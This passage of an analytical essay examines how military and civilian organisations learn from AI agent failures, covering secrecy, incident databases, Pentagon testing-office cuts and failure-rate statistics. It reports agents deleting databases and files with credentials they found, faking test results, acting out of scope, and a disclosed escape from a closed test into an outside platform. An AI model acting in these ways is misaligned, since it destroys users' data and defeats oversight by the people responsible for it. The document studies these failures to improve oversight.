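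A headquarters can also test whether its checks are independent. Airport security agencies project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, a staff could similarly plant 200 known errors in agent-written reports and record which reviewers miss which ones. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20. If their misses are independent, the expected number of errors missed by all three is about 0.2, so there would probably be none. If half of each reviewer's misses have a cause shared by all three, they should all miss about ten of the same errors. Even a small trial would show the difference. Repeating it with some reviewers working from the original documents would show whether the AI summary caused the shared misses.

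Planted errors would also give reviewers something to find, which the crews at Minot seldom had. The organisers would have to remove every planted error afterwards, or the exercise could itself produce a false report.

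## Secrecy and learning from failure

A headquarters that planted errors in its AI agents' reports would learn which of its checks work, but the results would probably be classified, and other headquarters might never see them. People have learned from civilian failures they had no part in because somebody usually complained in public. An armed force that keeps its failures secret needs another way to share the lessons.

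### How a civilian failure becomes a lesson

After Jer Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion, reporters covered it, and Railway introduced its 48-hour delay for all its customers, most of whom had presumably never heard of PocketOS. When a company won't remedy a failure voluntarily, a court can make it pay, as a tribunal did with Air Canada.

AI incident databases keep records of failures after press coverage ends. The AI Incident Database, which includes Summer Yue's case, groups press reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to summarise news articles and classify events as incidents if AI has caused harm, or as hazards if harm is only plausible. The monitor lists *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* as a hazard because officials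 feared that enemies would analyse the reports with AI, but nobody had shown that they had. A developer can search such records before giving an agent new permissions. But both databases rely on public reports, so they miss failures that nobody has reported publicly.

Many civilian failures must be missing from the public record too, since a company whose agent fails in private has good reason to keep quiet. Publicity is also sometimes slow to bring about fixes, as it was with New York's MyCity chatbot.

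### The same deletion on a secret network

Suppose an agent on the military's secret network repeats the PocketOS error. It finds a credential in an unrelated file and uses it to delete a brigade's spare-parts database. A captain notices within minutes and restores the previous night's backup.

The captain can't post the log because it lists units and stocks, and publishing it could mean prison. Reporters will hear of the deletion only if somebody leaks it, which is how the near miss with the Chinese ship became public. Without a press report, the deletion won't be added to the incident databases. The supplier may not find out either, because its engineers need a security clearance to read the log and the captain may not know whom to tell.

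A brigade's missing spare parts are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If they led to a soldier's injury, a rule from a 1950 Supreme Court case would generally stop the soldier from suing the government. In other cases, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

That leaves the chain of command, where the captain can report the deletion and the brigade's administrators can remove the credential. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, but only if they have a reason to. Another brigade will learn of the fault only if someone writes a warning and makes sure it reaches them.

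Delay could be expensive. If 40 headquarters run the same faulty agent, and each has a 5 per cent chance of setting off the fault in any month, about two will lose data in the first month. Without a warning, about 18 will have lost data at least once by the end of the year:

*40 × (1 − 0.95¹²) ≈ 18*

Secrecy does not stop militaries from learning from civilian failures. Military administrators can read about PocketOS, and the commercial models they buy will include fixes that civilian complaints prompted. The faults most likely to remain unfixed are those that appear only in military use, such as a misread order or an instruction planted by an enemy in a captured document.

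### Sullivan's argument

Scott Sullivan's *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) explains why military AI may escape the pressures that restrain civilian AI. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, starts from the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are cautious and new systems are hard to fit into old routines. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception. Sullivan adds that competition rewards armed forces for adopting AI early, and gives three reasons why they then get less corrective feedback.

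The losses from military AI fall on people other than those who build or use it. A company with a bad chatbot may lose customers or a lawsuit, but taxpayers pay for a failed weapons project, and a successful one can harm civilians near a target. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel's forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Militaries must legally weigh expected civilian harm for each strike separately, so total deaths can rise sharply even if every strike is lawful.

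The results are also hard to verify. A judge notices an invented citation, but after a strike it may be impossible to establish who was in the building. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, often by people who saw what they expected to see. Institutions have reasons to record a doubtful result as a success.

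Secrecy then keeps outsiders from checking. Classification withholds the data that independent researchers would need, and even the Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes.

The argument is convincing for targeting but weaker for staff work. If an agent grants leave to two people who were scheduled for guard duty, the office that used it will find out within days. Civilian agent failures also often harm people other than the user, as happened to PocketOS's customers.

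Armed forces also have a motive to learn from failure that companies lack, because their own people can die when equipment fails. But the official who buys a tool is seldom the soldier who depends on it, which weakens that motive. One of Sullivan's examples shows military feedback working quickly. Ukraine lets foreign companies try their weapons in combat, and the head of the programme boasts that technical and military experts respond almost at once. Sullivan fairly objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians carry the risk, but the companies still learn from the trials.

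### The withdrawn weapons-testing reports

The United States has long published reports on some of its military failures, but they became harder to find in 2026. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles jamming in Vietnam. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress every year. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of those reports from its public website, according to POGO, a watchdog group. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) explains that readers now need a Defense Department identity card.

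The Pentagon's stated reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). This is classification by aggregation, as with the brigade's sailing date. The worry is reasonable because a language model can read 25 annual reports in minutes and list every weakness they mention.

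The removal came too late to protect much, though, because any serious adversary could have copied the reports years ago. On 17 August, anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the Pentagon's site, and POGO has archived copies. The change would protect much more if it also covered future reports, but an official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether it does.

It may also be illegal. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quote the law that requires an unclassified version of each report, free of other restrictions (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). POGO points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

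Earlier administrations had also held back test results. The Center for Public Integrity quotes Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, explaining why a report was kept off the website: "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) describes a public report that omitted performance data on more than 20 programmes. In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked an annual review of the F-35 fighter by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that this was the first time in two decades of such reviews.

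The testing reports mostly concern weapons such as aircraft and missiles, so removing the reports probably hides few failures of office agents. But the Pentagon's reasoning applies even more strongly to agents. An enemy who learns which planted sentence misleads an AI agent doing intelligence work can use it the same day, whereas news that a jet's radar is behind schedule is of little immediate use. A public report could describe the type of failure without quoting the sentence.

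### The cuts to the testing office

The office that writes these reports had already shrunk. In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant work and said this would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to the staffing tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

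The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or been cancelled. Staffing fell proportionally more, so the number of programmes per authorised post rose from 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026.

Staff told GAO that they each now oversaw more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They also had fewer secure rooms, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

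These warnings come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) rightly notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a fault reaching troops. But such a case would be hard to find if the testing office had stopped looking, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route. Unlike a classified fault, one that no tester has looked for is hidden from officials with every clearance as well as from the public.

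### Lessons that nobody had to collect

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has a more direct role in learning from AI failures. Its task was to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026 only three of its ten authorised posts were filled, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The council through which the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, says that during that gap officials in four parts of the department ran into difficulties the council could have helped with. It also mentions a Marine Corps complaint that the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

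In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected someone to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Ten answers are too few to represent the whole department. Still, an office that does not know whether anyone is monitoring a system is unlikely to have a plan for recording its errors.

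GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO-26-107859, April 2026) found that four agencies, including the Pentagon, did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI. Officials said their policies did not require it, and all four agencies agreed to change those policies. Secrecy cannot be the main reason why they did not collect lessons, because the other three agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, were civilian. The report concerns matters such as contract terms and testing requirements, so it offers little evidence on how agencies handle an agent's mistakes.

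Secrecy made the Pentagon harder to audit. GAO chose its civilian examples largely from public inventories of AI systems, but had to choose the military ones from a classified list of more than 200 activities. The Pentagon is exempt from the inventory that GAO used to study other agencies' generative AI. Even the Pentagon's own research office estimates that it knows only about 70 to 80 per cent of what the services are developing in AI and several other advanced fields, according to The Washington Times (2026).

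By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was higher. Two months later its staff had built 103,000 agents. A list of 378 uses could not show which of those agents had failed, or whether two had failed in the same way.

### How military aviation learns in secret

Armed forces can learn from failures without publicity, as military aviation shows. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two separate investigations. A safety board looks for the cause so that the service can prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, which means the Air Force will not use their statements to discipline them or to defend itself in a lawsuit. The promise does not cover lies. A second board receives the factual evidence but not the confidential statements, takes its own testimony and writes a public report.

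The promise matters because the people who know most about a crash often have the most to lose. A mechanic who skipped an inspection may admit it to the safety board but not to a lawyer. Representatives of the aircraft's manufacturers can receive the same promise. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* that freedom of information law did not require the Air Force to release statements made under this promise.

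The findings then go to the units that fly the same aircraft, and named offices have to respond to the recommendations. The services can also act before an investigation ends. An Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan on 29 November 2023, killing eight people, and a week later the services grounded all their Ospreys. The public report, which blamed a gearbox failure and the crew's decision to keep flying despite warnings, appeared the following August.

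The Air Force's rate of serious accidents has fallen from over 40 per 100,000 flying hours in the late 1940s to at most a few in recent years. Better engines and training account for much of the fall, so nobody can say how much confidential investigation contributed. But the record does show that an organisation can learn without publishing its witnesses' statements.

No public account describes anything like this for AI agents. The closest thing is a plan, mentioned in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, for a branch of the Pentagon's AI office to gather and share lessons from responsible-AI tools and good practice. Sharing good practice is useful, but it is different from investigating a failure, for example by asking an analyst exactly what they typed before a false report went out.

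Current rules may discourage honest answers. Central Command's chatbot users had to sign for the output they presented, which gave them a reason to keep quiet if they later found a mistake in it. An investigator who could promise confidentiality would probably hear about more of these mistakes.

The aviation system would have to change to handle agents. The military grades accidents mainly by injury and the cost of damage, and the false report about the Chinese ship apparently caused neither. Staff may also never notice a wrong sentence in a brief, while a crash is hard to miss. A safety board for agents would therefore have to investigate near misses and look for unreported errors. It would need the agents' tool calls, investigators cleared for every network, and the authority to suspend a model on all those networks, much as the services grounded the Osprey.

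Secrecy can also keep investigators' findings from people who need them. CBS News reports that the Pentagon raised the classification of the results of nuclear weapons inspections so that adversaries would learn less about weaknesses. Lax handling of nuclear weapons had become a public scandal after the 2007 flight from Minot. The Air Force can still correct the failings its inspectors find, but outsiders can no longer tell whether it has.

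### What an empty record is worth

Few failures of military agents are publicly known. They may be rare, or the public may seldom hear of them. A year without reported failures is stronger evidence that failures are rare when a larger share of them becomes public. The table compares two imaginary armed forces, one with five serious agent failures a year and one with 50. The last column applies to someone who starts out thinking the two numbers equally likely and then hears of no failures for a year.

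| Share of failures that become public | Chance of a silent year with 5 failures | Chance of a silent year with 50 failures | Belief in the lower number after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 2% | 90% | 36% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 78% | 56% |

A year with no publicly reported failures is excellent evidence of the lower number if one failure in ten becomes public, but very little evidence if only one in 200 does. Outsiders don't know the real share for military agents, and it surely differs between networks. A mistake on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform is much more likely to reach a reporter than one in a special access programme.

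The same table also gives critics no grounds for treating silence as evidence of hidden disasters. An outsider who began with a low estimate of the failure rate has no reason to raise it just because the Pentagon has published nothing.

The Pentagon could improve the evidence at little risk by publishing how many agent errors its staff report each year, how serious they are and how many sessions they come from. An enemy could not use these figures to work out how to cause another error. The first year's figures would probably look alarming, because staff who had nowhere to report an agent's mistakes before would start reporting them.

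## What incident counts and improving models allow anyone to forecast

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the total number of uses. The Pentagon has said how often its staff use agents but not how often the agents fail. Outsiders who study civilian agents have long lists of failures but no count of successful uses. Neither set of figures is enough to calculate a rate, and because models are improving quickly, even an accurate rate for 2025 might be a poor guide to 2026.

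### What the lists of incidents contain

The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports about Lemkin's lost database and names the people and companies involved. It doesn't give the number of people who used Replit's agent that month without losing anything, which probably only Replit knows.

The number of entries can also differ from the number of events. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is one entry in its monitor, but it summarises an article about a general trend. A count of entries would therefore combine trends with single incidents, such as a deletion.

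People are also far more likely to report dramatic failures than minor ones. Suppose that agents make 1,000 errors, of which 990 are minor and ten are dramatic. If the press reports one in 1,000 minor errors and half of the dramatic ones, the public hears of about one minor error and five dramatic ones. Dramatic errors are then 1 per cent of all errors but about 83 per cent of those the public hears about. A reader who relied on the press would underestimate how often agents fail and overestimate the share of failures that are dramatic.

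Surveys don't depend on press coverage. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports one by the research firm EMA, but the 65 per cent is a share of organisations, not of agent uses. If each organisation had run 10,000 agent tasks, a failure rate of about one in 9,500 would produce that result, and if each had run a million, a rate of about one in 950,000 would be enough.

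### Cyera's 188 cases

A much larger count comes from Cyera, a data security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the records and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases. In 188 of these, an autonomous system harmed an organisation with no attacker involved.

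Cyera benefits from a large number, because two months later it was promoting a product called Agent Guardian in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). It is also unclear what the number counts, because Halamish and Tokarev elsewhere define the 188 as cases that involved live company systems, which is a different group. Their three categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Three of the cases each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, which may be a coincidence or one story counted three times. They also describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Crane had announced its recovery a month earlier.

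The collection is more useful as a set of examples than as a count. It includes 65 deletions of files, code or databases, mostly by coding agents, but only 23 "silent" failures, in which an agent invented records or faked test results without alerting anyone. This difference probably reflects what people notice more than what agents do. Errors in staff estimates and summaries tend to be silent, so the count probably misses the errors a headquarters should expect most often. Halamish and Tokarev accept that they are probably seeing only a fraction of the problem.

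They found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. Wider use would certainly produce more failures, but more reporters looking for failures would also produce more cases, and nobody can use this count to separate the two effects.

### 1.1 million sessions and the rule of three

By mid-April 2026, Pentagon staff had run 1.1 million sessions with their agents and were adding about 180,000 a week, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon has published no incident count, but a generous assumption would be that none of those sessions ended in a serious failure.

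Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records with no failures. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. For example, a printer that has printed 30 pages without jamming could still jam on up to one page in ten, because a printer that jams that often will print 30 pages without jamming about 4 per cent of the time.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each session fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

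*chance of no failures in n sessions = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ*

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* × *n* is about 3. For the Pentagon's sessions, the limit is

*3 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 2.7 serious failures per million sessions*

At the 95 per cent confidence level, if the true rate were above 2.7 serious failures per million sessions, more than a million sessions would pass without one less than one time in 20. The true rate could be far lower, but this record does not rule out a rate of 2.7 per million. At 180,000 sessions a week, that rate would produce 0.49 serious failures a week, or about 25 a year.

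The limit is also an average over very different tasks. Most sessions are probably low-risk drafting, and a session that could not have caused serious harm is no evidence about those that could. The table applies the rule only to the sessions that carried a real risk, and then shows what would happen if all weekly sessions were that risky.

| Share of sessions that could cause serious harm | Highest rate consistent with no failures | Failures a week if every session were that risky |
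|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 per million | 0.5 |
| 10% | 27 per million | 5 |
| 1% | 273 per million | 49 |

A clean record in drafting would therefore be weak support for moving agents to riskier work.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because many sessions use the same popular agent. If its instructions contain a mistake that matters only at the end of the financial year, all of its sessions in March and April will go well, and then many will fail together.

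A new model also partly resets the record. At April's pace, staff would run about 770,000 sessions in 30 days, which is how quickly Hegseth wants new models to reach the forces. If the Pentagon replaced its model every 30 days, the rule could not put the limit for any one model below about 3.9 per million sessions. Results from the previous model would still be some evidence about the new one, and stronger evidence the more alike the two are.

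### Longer tasks at even odds

The models of late 2026 are very different from those of 2025 on most measures of ability. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

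Agents have made similar progress on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real paid projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Failures caused by incompetence should become rarer as models improve. But a 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and no headquarters would accept that failure rate for a fuel order. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, but not a 99 per cent one, which would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few faulty ones. METR may be right to expect that the 99 per cent horizon is growing at a similar pace, since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have moved together, but nobody has measured it.

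The horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The November update added work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark estimates with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of fast progress, but staff work in a military headquarters is surely closer to those companies' daily work than to well-defined benchmark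 tasks.

### Whether reliability improves too

Researchers at Princeton University tested reliability separately from ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. One of their measures scores how alike the five results are:

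*consistency on a task = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²*

An agent that always succeeds scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. All the models had low consistency scores, and the newest were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

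Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, though most handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Two officers who ask for the same fuel estimate in different words could therefore get different answers without knowing it. Overall reliability hardly improved on the general tasks but improved moderately on the more structured airline tasks, which gives armed forces another reason to prefer narrow tasks.

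The same tests also provide good evidence for the optimists' view. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. Their confidence in their answers also matched their results more closely. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. The results may not hold for the models of December 2026, because the tests used only two sets of tasks, another AI model judged the violations, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

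Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can still be a useful assistant, but should not act alone. Progress in reducing unauthorised actions has also been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol took them more often than the weaker GPT-5.5, while GPT-6 Astra took them less often than Sol.

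### The same deletions by newer models

Deletions like those of 2025 have continued with much stronger models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. In September 2026, an agent repairing software for analysing stock options deleted about 48,000 files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to.

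In both cases, the agent had permission to delete but was wrong about what it was deleting, as Sol was when it erased users' HOME folders. This type of failure has persisted through several generations of models from two companies, which is clear even without a count of the deletions.

An older model can also run in place of a newer one, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the prompt-injection tests of Fable 5.1. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety software had switched a user to Opus 4.8 before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed to it.

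### Why incidents can rise while models improve

Even if every new model were safer than the last, the number of incidents could go up:

*incidents = failures per use × number of uses*

If the failure rate falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, incidents double. Suppose the Pentagon's agents had one serious failure per million sessions in April 2026. At 180,000 sessions a week, that would be about nine failures a year. If a better model cut the rate to one in ten million but staff ran 3.6 million sessions a week, there would be about 19 a year.

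Both sides of the argument could then cite accurate figures. An officer using an agent would face a tenth of the previous risk, while an official responsible for the whole department would receive twice as many reports. Total harm also depends on how severe each failure is. If agents moved from drafting to booking transport over the same period, 19 failures could do much more than twice the damage that nine did earlier.

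A fall in reported incidents can be equally misleading, because journalists may simply have lost interest in deleted databases.

### Testing the 2025 record against 2026

Predictions made in December 2025 from the public cases alone would have been accurate about the type of failure seen over the next year and fairly accurate about its triggers. The Replit case suggested that agents with write access to live data would sometimes destroy it, and the PocketOS, Sol and 48,000-file cases followed. Several of the 2026 cases began when an agent met an obstacle, such as a credential that did not match, and improvised instead of asking.

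The frequency was much harder to predict. Extrapolating from Cyera's 27 cases in 11 months would have given about 15 over the next six months, but the real number was evidently far higher. Severity was no easier to predict, because it depended on facts outside the model. PocketOS had a surviving copy of its data, but the owner of the 48,000 files had no remote backup and could not recover the project's file history.

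Predictions about types of failure look better in hindsight than they were, because with so many incidents it is easy to find one that fits. Some types, such as invented citations to published law, have become less common. More capable agents can also fail in new ways. According to Cyera, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents running Sol and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a closed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nothing in the Replit or vending-machine cases would have suggested this kind of failure.

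A headquarters can use the civilian record to decide what to test and which permissions to withhold, but it has to measure its own error rate. Reviewing a random sample of sessions would avoid the reporting bias. If experts checked 300 randomly chosen staff estimates against the original documents and found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the model's serious-error rate below 1 per cent. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million sessions would take three million checks, so a headquarters has to guard against the rarest and worst failures by limiting what the agent can do.
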